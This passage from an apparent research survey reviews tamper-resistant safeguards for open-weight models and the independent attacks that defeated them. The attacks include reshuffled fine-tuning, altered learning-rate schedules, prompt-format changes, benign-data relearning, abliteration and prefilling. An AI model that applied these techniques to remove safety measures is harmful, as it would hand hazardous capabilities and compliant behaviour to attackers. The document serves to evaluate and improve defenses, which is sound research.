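Filtering does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then put the passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented correct answers in this test. Combining it with filtering also protected better against several other attacks. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model's help to understand it, which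 limits the harm for easily searchable facts.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. In some studies, removing toxic text from pre-training data made models easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise technical facts from a small set of documents, but can develop a tendency to be rude or to comply with requests without such documents. Deep Ignorance is therefore not a way to make refusals durable. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology to make relearning even harder, but found no convincing benefit.

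### Whether honest users can still train the model

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model perfectly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Any method that works by making training difficult has a milder form of the same problem.

There is less evidence on trainability than on attacks. The RepNoise paper reports that a model trained with RepNoise can still learn harmless tasks. The table gives results for three other methods.

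| Method | Harmless training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, biology safeguard | Economics texts | Economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% |
| TAR, chemistry safeguard | Economics texts | Economics accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.8% |
| SDD | Chat conversations | General knowledge rose from 47.04% to 49.14% |
| BECON | News classification | 88.47%, compared with 84.10% for an unprotected model |
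| BECON | Film review classification | 93.50%, compared with 93.90% |
| BECON | School math | 15.97%, compared with 18.17% |

Only the BECON results include the comparison that the trainability condition requires, with an unprotected model given the same training. Those results are mostly good, but the BECON model lost about an eighth of its accuracy on math. The TAR models could clearly learn some economics, though perhaps more slowly than usual. Tamirisa and colleagues used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶ for the economics test, a tenth or less of the rate in most of their attacks. A user whose task needs a higher rate might have more trouble, because TAR trains the model to resist higher-rate updates on hazardous data.

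These methods can also protect honest users from accidental drift. Some of TAR's simulated attacks for the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards used only harmless data, so those safeguards also had to survive ordinary training. After the economics training, WMDP accuracy rose from 28.1% to 30.1% for the biology model and fell from 28.4% to 27.5% for the chemistry model.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer test, training their models on Wikipedia text with the same settings as their attacks. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A safeguard that an honest user can remove by training on harmless text offers little protection against either accidental drift or intentional tampering. Another advantage of filtering is that it produces an ordinary model, with no mechanism designed to obstruct later training.

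Economics, film reviews and school math have little in common with weapons or viruses. Training on them moves the weights in different directions from harmful training, so a defense can block the harmful training and still allow the rest. This should be much harder when a legitimate task resembles the harmful one. If a vaccine laboratory fine-tunes a model on virology papers, many of its updates will resemble an attacker's, and a defense that flattens the slope of the loss for the attacker will also flatten it for the laboratory.

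The TAR paper acknowledges a version of this problem. When TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also becomes worse at harmless tasks, so honest users have to make sure their data contains none of the restricted material, or they may end up with a poor model and no obvious explanation. SDD creates a similar risk by design, since some harmful requests in a customer-service log could cause the same decline as an attack. A typical dataset has 1,000 or more examples, and few users will check every one.

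A filtered model fails more predictably for the vaccine laboratory because it lacks the knowledge. The laboratory can put the relevant papers in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of such papers. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict this option to people it trusts.

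## Independent attacks on tamper-resistance claims

Most evidence for tamper-resistant training comes from each method's developers, who also chose the attacks used to test it. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues independently tested two of these methods, RepNoise and TAR, because both papers state their threat models clearly and define what counts as failure. They mostly used attacks that the developers had said their methods could resist.

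### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attacks on the released models. They kept the same code, data, settings and scoring, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently for each of five runs. RepNoise's original code kept the order fixed and generated answers without randomness, so every run gave the same result.

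The researchers reproduced the published RepNoise results when they kept the data in a fixed order. When they shuffled it, the published figures fell within the range of their five runs, but some runs did far more damage than those figures showed. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the same attack made the unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat.

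An independent evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps on the model with the biology safeguard. Before the attacks, this model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. The TAR paper reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

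The original figures were accurate for the runs they came from, but a single run is a poor test of an attack whose outcome depends on chance. If an attack works with 40% of random seeds, a developer who tries it once has a 60% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker can keep trying new seeds until it works.

### Training code, schedules and averages

The attack code also affected the results. RepNoise's code mistakenly trained the model to predict padding, the filler that makes examples in a batch equally long, as well as the harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a widely used public training library, it succeeded more often and left the protected model as vulnerable as the unprotected one. Developers can easily overlook such a bug because it makes their defense look better. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable with standard code.

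The researchers also found that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train the defense and run the attack. The original results were therefore weak evidence that RepNoise generalizes to harmful questions outside that data.

TAR's resistance depended heavily on how the learning rate changed during the attack. Under some of the original settings, the first few steps produced very large gradients and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, so it could not relearn the biology. With a schedule that avoided the jump, the attack succeeded consistently without more data or steps. TAR's resistance may therefore have come largely from unstable training at the start. Many people use such schedules for ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker could get past the defense without knowing how it works.

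Qi and colleagues also criticized how the TAR paper reported its results. The first version averaged over 28 attacks, but 20 of these trained on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely succeeded in both the TAR paper's tests and the new ones. Suppose those two attacks had raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 had left it at 28%. The average would be 30.6%, not far above guessing, although anyone who tried LoRA would have recovered most of the knowledge. The published version averages each attack over three seeds, which makes the figures more reliable but still doesn't show the best run.

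### Prompt format and side effects

In one test, Qi and colleagues recovered some of the missing knowledge without changing any weights. The usual way to run WMDP is to give the model a bare question and compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. By this measure, the first released TAR model, TAR-Bio-v1, appeared to have almost none of the knowledge tested. The researchers then put the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format and had the model write out its answers in full. GPT-4o or human readers identified which option each answer chose, and the model's accuracy was above 45%.

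Tamirisa and colleagues traced this failure to their data, where a set of instructions meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology it was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, TAR-Bio-v2, which did not have the same weakness, so the first model's failure was evidence of a mistake in preparing it rather than a flaw in the method.

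However, the second version handled harmless biology worse. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and TAR-Bio-v2 often answered with nonsense. They measured the fluency of the answers by how improbable their wording was under GPT-2, an older language model. The original model scored 3.8, the first TAR version 5.0 and the second 16.4, where higher means less fluent.

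They also ran a wider set of tests than the TAR paper did. The first six rows of the table show the percentage of correct answers, so higher is better. The last two show the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
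| Competition math (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR paper had used MMLU to measure how much its safeguards reduced the model's performance, and found a moderate loss. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a coherent solution. On school math, the score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 because the model often produced nonsense, so few people would want to use it even if it resisted tampering well.

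The last two rows show accidental drift caused by a safety method. The developers changed the weights to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, and as a side effect the model answered more harmful requests of other kinds. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had forgotten some of its refusal training, much as models do when customers fine-tune them on harmless data.

### Hazardous knowledge restored by harmless training

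Both RepNoise and TAR aim to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues proposed testing this by training the model on data that does not contain that information. If the information is gone, this training should not bring it back.

TAR did not withstand fine-tuning on ordinary biology texts. Its developers had divided their biology data into hazardous texts, whose content the model should unlearn, and ordinary texts, whose content it should retain. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR-Bio-v2 only on the ordinary texts, and this largely restored its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The results were similar with the developers' code and with standard code.

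This result matters for both threat models. An attacker would not need to collect any dangerous texts, which removes one of the main obstacles O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers. A biologist who fine-tuned the model on ordinary papers might also undo the safeguard by accident. With no reason to test for knowledge of weapons, the biologist would probably not notice and might then share the model.

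The ordinary biology texts may have contained some hazardous material, as the instruction data for the first version had. That would weaken the conclusion that TAR had only hidden the knowledge. It would make little difference to the biologist, whose own collection of papers probably contains at least as much hazardous material.

Tamirisa and colleagues had found that training on economics texts did not restore hazardous knowledge. The two results are compatible because the economics test used a different subject and a learning rate ten times lower. Since both differed, the comparison does not show whether training on economics texts at a higher rate would also undo the safeguard.

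RepNoise failed a similar check. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the protected model again answered many harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two sets of examples, one that taught the model to adopt an absolutely obedient persona and one made up of Alpaca samples from an earlier study of harmless data that weakens safety. The experiment is good evidence that the harmful information was still in the model, but it can't be used to estimate how often fine-tuning weakens safety by accident, because neither set is a random sample of what ordinary users train on.

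Qi and colleagues note that some defenses may make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case. They would also count a defense that protects only against harmless changes as progress, provided its developers state that limit openly. But a method that fails against attackers does not necessarily protect against harmless changes. RepNoise and TAR would need to be tested on the data and settings that ordinary users choose, and the results with harmless data are a reason to doubt that they would pass.

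### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of the 2025 conference version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Between the two versions, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data, and their revised threat model assumes an attacker who can run only about 500. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't directly contradict the revised claim, but they don't support it either. An attack with a more stable schedule might succeed in fewer steps.

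How long the resistance lasts seems to depend partly on how much computation the developer puts into training. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks in TAR's training from 8 to 64 steps, and models trained against longer attacks resisted a real attack for longer. They also acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around any such safeguard.

Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in March 2026. They wrote that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. But as far as they knew, outside researchers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, even for methods designed to resist tampering. They added that methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

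This comparison mixes two units, since each training step uses a whole batch of examples. RepNoise's longest attack used 10,000 examples in batches of four, or 2,500 steps. A 500-step attack on TAR with batches of 64 uses 32,000 examples. RepNoise's claim therefore covers more steps than TAR's but fewer examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison in the TamperBench paper with both figures in steps, which may exaggerate the gap. TAR's original and revised claims, however, are both in steps, and the number fell by a factor of ten.

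### What a broken or surviving defense shows

One successful attack within the stated budget disproves a claim of worst-case security, no matter how many other attacks failed. It does not show that the defense is useless against weaker attackers or that an improved version would fail in the same way.

Surviving a set of attacks is much weaker evidence. Suppose a defense survives 28 harmless fine-tuning runs, chosen at random from what ordinary users do. If the runs are independent, a standard calculation puts the failure rate in ordinary use below about 10%, with 95% confidence:

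1 − 0.05^(1/28) ≈ 0.10.

This calculation doesn't work for an attacker, because attackers don't choose at random. The 29th attack may be one that the developer never considered, and the failure of the first 28 is little evidence that it will fail too. Those failures can support a narrower claim about the 28 attacks and close variations of them. Even for ordinary users, the figure depends on a representative sample of runs, and 28 versions of the same run would not be representative.

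Qi and colleagues therefore recommend designing attacks for the particular defense, running them with several seeds, and reporting the worst result. They point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which defenses published at leading conferences repeatedly failed against slightly adapted attacks. Apart from changing the prompt format, they attacked RepNoise and TAR only by fine-tuning, which the two methods are claimed to resist, but an attacker has other options.

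### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that harmful fine-tuning often teaches a model nothing new and only stops it from refusing to share facts it learned in pre-training. If so, an attacker could use any method that stops refusals, including some that need no training.

The researchers tested two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on versions of it that they had protected with TAR or SEAM. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress a direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusal. Prefilling leaves the weights alone and supplies the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. SEAM, like SDD, aims to make harmful training ruin the model. The protected versions were meant to preserve refusals, not to remove knowledge, and TAR had already worked less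 well for refusal than for knowledge removal in its own paper. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Test set | Protection | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
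| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues report that attack success against the protected models, including smaller models and two other model families, rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The exception to the low starting rate is TAR on HarmBench, which answered 29% of the requests without any attack.

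The evidence against SEAM is strong. Abliteration made it almost as compliant as the unprotected model, and its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker would still have a useful model.

It is less clear whether the attack defeats TAR, partly because of how the researchers counted successes. They produced up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful answer. When they picked a single version in advance, SEAM still answered 58% of BeaverTails requests, but TAR answered only 6%, compared with 5% before the attack. On AdvBench, the single version of TAR answered 30%.

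An attacker can keep many versions of a model and try them all, but 96 attempts also give the automatic judge 96 chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If such mistakes were independent and happened 1% of the time, a model that always refused would appear to answer 62% of requests. The real error rate must be lower than that, given TAR's 26% on BeaverTails, but errors could still account for some of TAR's increase.

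Other figures in the paper are worse for TAR. In a separate analysis of how many versions an attacker needs, abliteration succeeded on 77% of HarmBench requests rather than 33%. With a different judge, it succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests. A small Gemma model protected with TAR answered 76% of requests after abliteration. TAR also reduced general capability again, lowering the Llama model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Some of the model's apparent resistance may come from being less able to answer anything well.

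A second study from 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also found that safeguards built to resist harmful training were brittle against attacks that involved no training. It tested three open-weight models, including SafeLM, whose developers built safety into pre-training, and one with a self-destructive safeguard. Some attacks combined malicious instructions with prefilling, while others suppressed refusal in the model's internal activations. The attacks substantially raised the rates of harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

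TAR's threat model covers only fine-tuning and explicitly excludes jailbreaks, so these results do not disprove its developers' claim. They do show that the claim leaves out some of the easiest methods available to a real attacker. The results also have little bearing on accidental drift. Abliteration does not happen by accident when someone trains a model to write customer-service letters, so a safeguard that fails against it might still survive ordinary use.

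### ART, a defense against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (*ART*), which resembles TAR but simulates a different attack. During training, the developer temporarily abliterates the model in the way that most helps it give harmful answers. The developer then updates the original weights so that the abliterated version is less likely to give those answers and the original model still refuses.

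ART made abliteration less effective on a small Gemma model, both alone and combined with other defenses. ART alone lowered the share of BeaverTails requests that the model answered after abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered that share from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, although adding it to TAR reduced them from 13.5% to 5%.

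The researchers then compared defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against abliteration and fine-tuning, using training data that was 10% harmful. The table gives the percentage of BeaverTails requests that succeeded.

| Protection | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
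| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and TAR gave only modest protection against abliteration. Each works mainly against the kind of attack it simulates in training. Combining them gave the best overall result, but the model still gave harmful answers to two thirds of requests after abliteration. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defense would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself, which is the aim of filtering the pre-training data.

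ART's results come from its designers, who tested it against the attack used in its training and one kind of fine-tuning. Before Qi and colleagues repeated TAR's tests, the evidence for TAR also came from its designers, though they had tested it against many more attacks.

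## Benchmarks that test accidental and malicious changes

Most of the studies described so far are hard to compare because each used its own models, attacks and judges. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, which applies harmless and harmful changes to the same models and scores the results in the same way. It therefore offers the most direct comparison of accidental and malicious changes.

### How TamperBench works

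The benchmark covers 21 open-weight models, some with built-in defenses, and nine ways of tampering with them. Six of these fine-tune the model on harmful examples. They are plain full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in French, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines the harmful examples with wording from jailbreak prompts. Another attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The last two represent accidental drift and fine-tune the model, with or without LoRA, on 1,350 samples from BookCorpus, a collection of ordinary book text.

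Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack. A search program varies the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the prompt format and the size of any LoRA, using earlier results to look for more harmful settings. They measure harm with StrongREJECT and apply the 10% limit on lost usefulness to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

Without this limit, the search would have picked a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18% after full fine-tuning. The limit is still only a rough check of usefulness. Large losses on MMLU-Pro usually came with large losses in math, conversation and following instructions, but they had no clear relation to scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. The check therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model is good at biology.

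None of the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters resisted the malicious attacks, and their average scores afterward were between 0.82 and 0.85. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models.

### A defense that helped only with harmless training

Contrastive representation learning (CRL) trains a model so that different harmful prompts produce similar activations, which should prevent it from answering any of them in detail. The table shows the result most directly relevant to the two threat models, a comparison of a released CRL model with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

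| Model | Harmfulness after benign fine-tuning, average | Harmfulness after malicious attacks, average | Most harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| CRL | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

CRL reduced harmfulness after benign fine-tuning by about a quarter but had almost no effect on harmfulness after malicious attacks. A developer who tested only with harmless data would see an improvement, but it would not show that the model resists attackers. However, this result comes from one defended model, and CRL's designers meant it to stop attacks on prompts and their internal representations, not fine-tuning of any kind.

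TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, slightly reduced the harm from malicious changes. The released TAR model's most harmful result was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap is due to formatting, because the model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded the answers by content, the score rose only to 24%.

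TamperBench's utility limit is weaker for TAR than for other models. The limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could qualify with about 16%, not far above the 10% or so expected from guessing. The size of TAR's benefit also depends on the judge. A second automatic judge gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger gap than under the main judge.

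The study's assessment of CRL changed between versions. In the February 2026 abstract, Triplet, apparently the same method, was listed as a leading defense. According to the revised abstract, current defenses of this type largely fail. Much of the change is probably due to the larger openly harmful attacks, which used 64 examples in the first version and 1,350 in the revised one.

### What the benign score measures

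The benign scores come from the same search as the malicious ones. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings on the harmless text and keep the one that makes the model most harmful. In the earlier notation, each benign score is

max H(mₛ(θ)), over the settings s tried, with U(mₛ(θ)) ≥ 0.9 U(θ),

where mₛ means training on the harmless text with settings s. The benign average is the mean of two such maxima, one for full fine-tuning and one for LoRA.

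TamperBench's search selects for harm, whereas an ordinary user would keep the run that did best at the task. Its benign score therefore measures the worst ordinary case, not typical drift, and comes close to measuring intentional tampering.

Because the harmless and harmful runs use the same selection rule, the difference between 0.35 and 0.85 in the undefended model comes from the data, not from extra search effort. The gap between a typical accident and a determined attack is probably wider, because a typical user doesn't search for harm.

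Because TamperBench reports the maximum score across runs, CRL's improvement may also not apply to average users. In an invented example, an undefended model scores 0.05 in 39 runs and 0.35 in one, while a defended model scores 0.20 in 39 runs and 0.26 in one. TamperBench would report 0.35 and 0.26, which favors the defense, but the averages would be 0.06 and 0.20, which favors the undefended model. CRL may well lower the average too, but readers can't tell from the published maxima.

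For the runs that pass the utility check, the maximum is an upper bound on the average, but only for the settings tried and for this text. Book passages are unlike the questions and answers that most companies train on, and Guan and colleagues showed that the choice of harmless samples can make a large difference. To estimate typical drift, a tester would need to draw datasets and settings from what users do and average the results without selecting for harm. TamperBench's software can already run a fixed list of settings, so most of the work would be finding out what users do.

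### Weak and strong attacks

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. On the Llama models, Targeted Vaccine and a data-rewriting method called CTRL reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, but average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

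The researchers checked whether faulty reimplementations of the defenses had caused these failures. Under a milder attack on Llama-2-7B, their version of Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03, and their version of SDD resisted training on ten harmful examples. Strong attacks therefore better explain the failures of most of the methods. RSN-Tune is an exception. It is meant to prevent accidental drift, but the researchers found no evidence that either their version or the original code reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning.

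Several of these defenses assume a weaker attacker than TamperBench's, so Hossain and colleagues added a test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With the benchmark's usual batches of 16, that is about 20 harmful examples. The strong LoRA attack can run 16 times as long on entirely harmful data. The test had three stages:

1. Search for the most damaging weak attack on the undefended model.
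2. Tune the defense's own settings to resist that attack.
3. Search again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model.

The last stage matters most, because the attacker can respond to the defense. Tuning the Booster defense lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates one step of an attack instead of 64, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the strong attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses, tuned or not.

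Booster's result on Qwen3-8B would be valuable to a fine-tuning service that screens out most harmful data and limits training length, and to an honest customer whose chat logs contain a few bad examples. It does not help with downloaded weights, since the score under the strong attack was at least 0.82.

TamperBench has some large gaps. Most of its models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In smaller tests on larger models without defenses, harmful LoRA training brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so size alone gave no protection. These tests included no harmless training. The benchmark also covers only defenses that try to preserve refusals. It leaves out filtering of the pre-training data, which so far has resisted longer attacks than any method applied after training.

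### SPQR and the unintentional adversary

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested only harmless changes, and only in text-to-image models. It defines an "unintentional adversary" as someone who fine-tunes on harmless data, doesn't want to restore harmful content and doesn't know what the safeguard removed. This is accidental drift, and "adversary" is misleading because nobody is choosing changes for their effect on safety.

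The researchers tested 11 methods for removing concepts such as nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open-weight image model, by fine-tuning each protected model in three ways. One used LoRA, another changed only the layers that connect text to images, and the third changed the whole image-generating network. The fine-tuning data included everyday photos with captions, similar photos captioned in four other languages, and artistic and medical images.

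Alam and colleagues fixed the settings in advance instead of searching for the most harmful ones, so SPQR comes closer to measuring average-case safety than TamperBench's benign score does. But three recipes with a single random seed are a small sample of what users do. For all 11 methods, fine-tuning improved image quality, and images matched their prompts at least as well as before. A customer who checked only image quality and prompt matching would think the model had improved, even where its safeguard had weakened.

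The robustness score depends on Δ, the change in harmfulness h after fine-tuning:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)).

A safeguard that doesn't change at all therefore gets 0.5, not 1, and a higher score means that fine-tuning made the model safer. The overall SPQR score is the harmonic mean of safety (S), prompt adherence (P), image quality (Q) and robustness:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R).

A model with perfect safety, adherence and quality that stayed exactly as safe after fine-tuning would score 0.8.

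The formula also makes small changes in h look large. The paper defines safety as 1 − h/100, so h is in percentage points. FMN, one of the weakest methods, has a robustness of 0.149 after full fine-tuning on everyday photos, which corresponds to a rise in h of only about 1.7 points. For comparison, a human check of 250 images found that the automatic judges had wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

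Some of the published values don't fit the definitions. The method SalUn has a safety score of 0.998, so its harmfulness starts at 0.2% and can't fall by more than 0.2 percentage points. Its robustness could therefore be at most 0.55, but the paper reports 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA. The text also gives the top method, RECE, an overall score of 0.608, while the results table lists 0.956. The scores are best read as a rough ranking, with RECE well ahead of FMN. Alam and colleagues recommend looking at the four components and at relative positions instead of the single number.

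They also tried to repair three of the models by reapplying the original safeguard after fine-tuning, which restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE and 60% for FMN.

### TamperTest and safety over the course of an attack

TamperTest has no test that uses only harmless data. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, wanted to know what happens during an attack, since most studies measure a model only before and after. They fine-tuned 11 models on biology data for 500 steps, in four different ways, and tested them every 100 steps. Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) combines them over an attack of T steps:

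TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run, not totals. Measuring throughout the run can reveal differences between models that a test at the end would miss. If the product drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at step 50, the average over 500 steps is 0.14, compared with 0.42 if it drops at step 400.

A low score can mean either that the attack succeeded or that the attacker would have a nearly useless model. If an attacked model answers 80% of the hazardous questions correctly and has a capability of 0.7, the attack has succeeded and the score is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The TAR model came last with 0.145 (the text gives 0.161) because its average capability was only 0.144, even though its average safety was 0.917.

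Even the high safety figure is doubtful. It implies that the TAR model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The model probably often failed to choose an answer, as it did in TamperBench. A model that guessed on every test would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a score of 0.19, which is higher than TAR's.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321 on Llama 3 8B. The undefended baseline, which Dahlgren and Muhamed say it outperformed, scored 0.316 but was a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the attack's batch size shifted the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two scores.

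Apart from this check, the attack settings were fixed, so the integral measures resistance to four specific recipes, not to an attacker who searches for the best one. It also stops at 500 steps, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

### What each score would let a developer claim

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluation. A developer who added one could make different claims depending on the score.

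| Good result on | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| TamperBench, benign average | In a search over training settings, one harmless text did not make the model very harmful | Ordinary customers' fine-tuning rarely weakens safety |
| TamperBench, weak attack | A short run with a few harmful examples does not remove the safeguard | The safeguard will survive in downloaded weights |
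| TamperBench, most harmful result | None of the listed attacks succeeded within the search budget | No affordable attack will succeed |
| SPQR, robustness | A few standard recipes with harmless data did not make an image model less safe | The safeguard resists someone who picks data or settings to defeat it |
| TamperTest, integral | The model balanced safety and capability well, on average, during four fixed attacks | The model was safe at the end, or would be under other settings |

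The table omits TamperBench's malicious average because it is easy to misuse. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks with post-training and 0.84 without it. Under the most harmful attack on each version, the scores were 0.85 and 0.89, so the apparent advantage of the post-trained version is half as large when the attacker can choose the method.

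## Theoretical arguments about whether safeguards can always be removed

Most of the defenses described so far failed against some attack, which leaves open whether a better defense could succeed. People often argue that none could, because anyone who has the weights can eventually train a safeguard away, and that building safeguards into open-weight models is therefore a waste of effort. This argument combines three claims that need separate support: that enough training can remove any safeguard, that removal takes few resources, and that a removable safeguard is worthless.

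### Training a replacement

Enough training can indeed defeat any safeguard, in a limited sense. Someone with unlimited data and computing power could discard the released weights and train a new model. Let C_remove be the lowest cost of turning the released model into a harmful one of the same ability, and C_new the cost of training such a model from nothing. An attacker can always ignore the release, so

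C_remove ≤ C_new.

An attacker who can train a replacement model can get around any safeguard, including one nobody has invented yet. This argument only sets an upper limit on the cost of removal, and it is equally true whether removal costs $5 or $50 million. The attacker could also train the replacement if the developer had never released anything, so the argument does not identify a weakness specific to open weights. Threat models such as TAR's therefore exclude attackers who could afford to train their own model.

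In practice, the most an attacker would have to spend to get around a safeguard is usually less than the full cost of training a model. The attacker may need only one narrow skill, not everything a general model learns in pre-training, and may be able to start from another open-weight model with weaker safeguards. A safeguard on one model therefore protects much less against attackers once someone releases an equally capable model without it.

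### How curvature limits the speed of training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati and colleagues looked for a guarantee that harmful training must be slow. Their method works in the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, but they prove that informed attackers can undo it in the security regime.

The researchers considered three ways to make training take more steps. A developer could leave the model in a bad local minimum, a region where every small change increases the loss. Such regions are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can carry the weights out of them. The developer could instead move the weights far from any harmful solution, but pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. The third option is to increase the curvature L, which measures how quickly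 the slope of the loss changes.

Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. Take a loss of ½Lx², whose lowest point is at x = 0. One training step with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηL)x.

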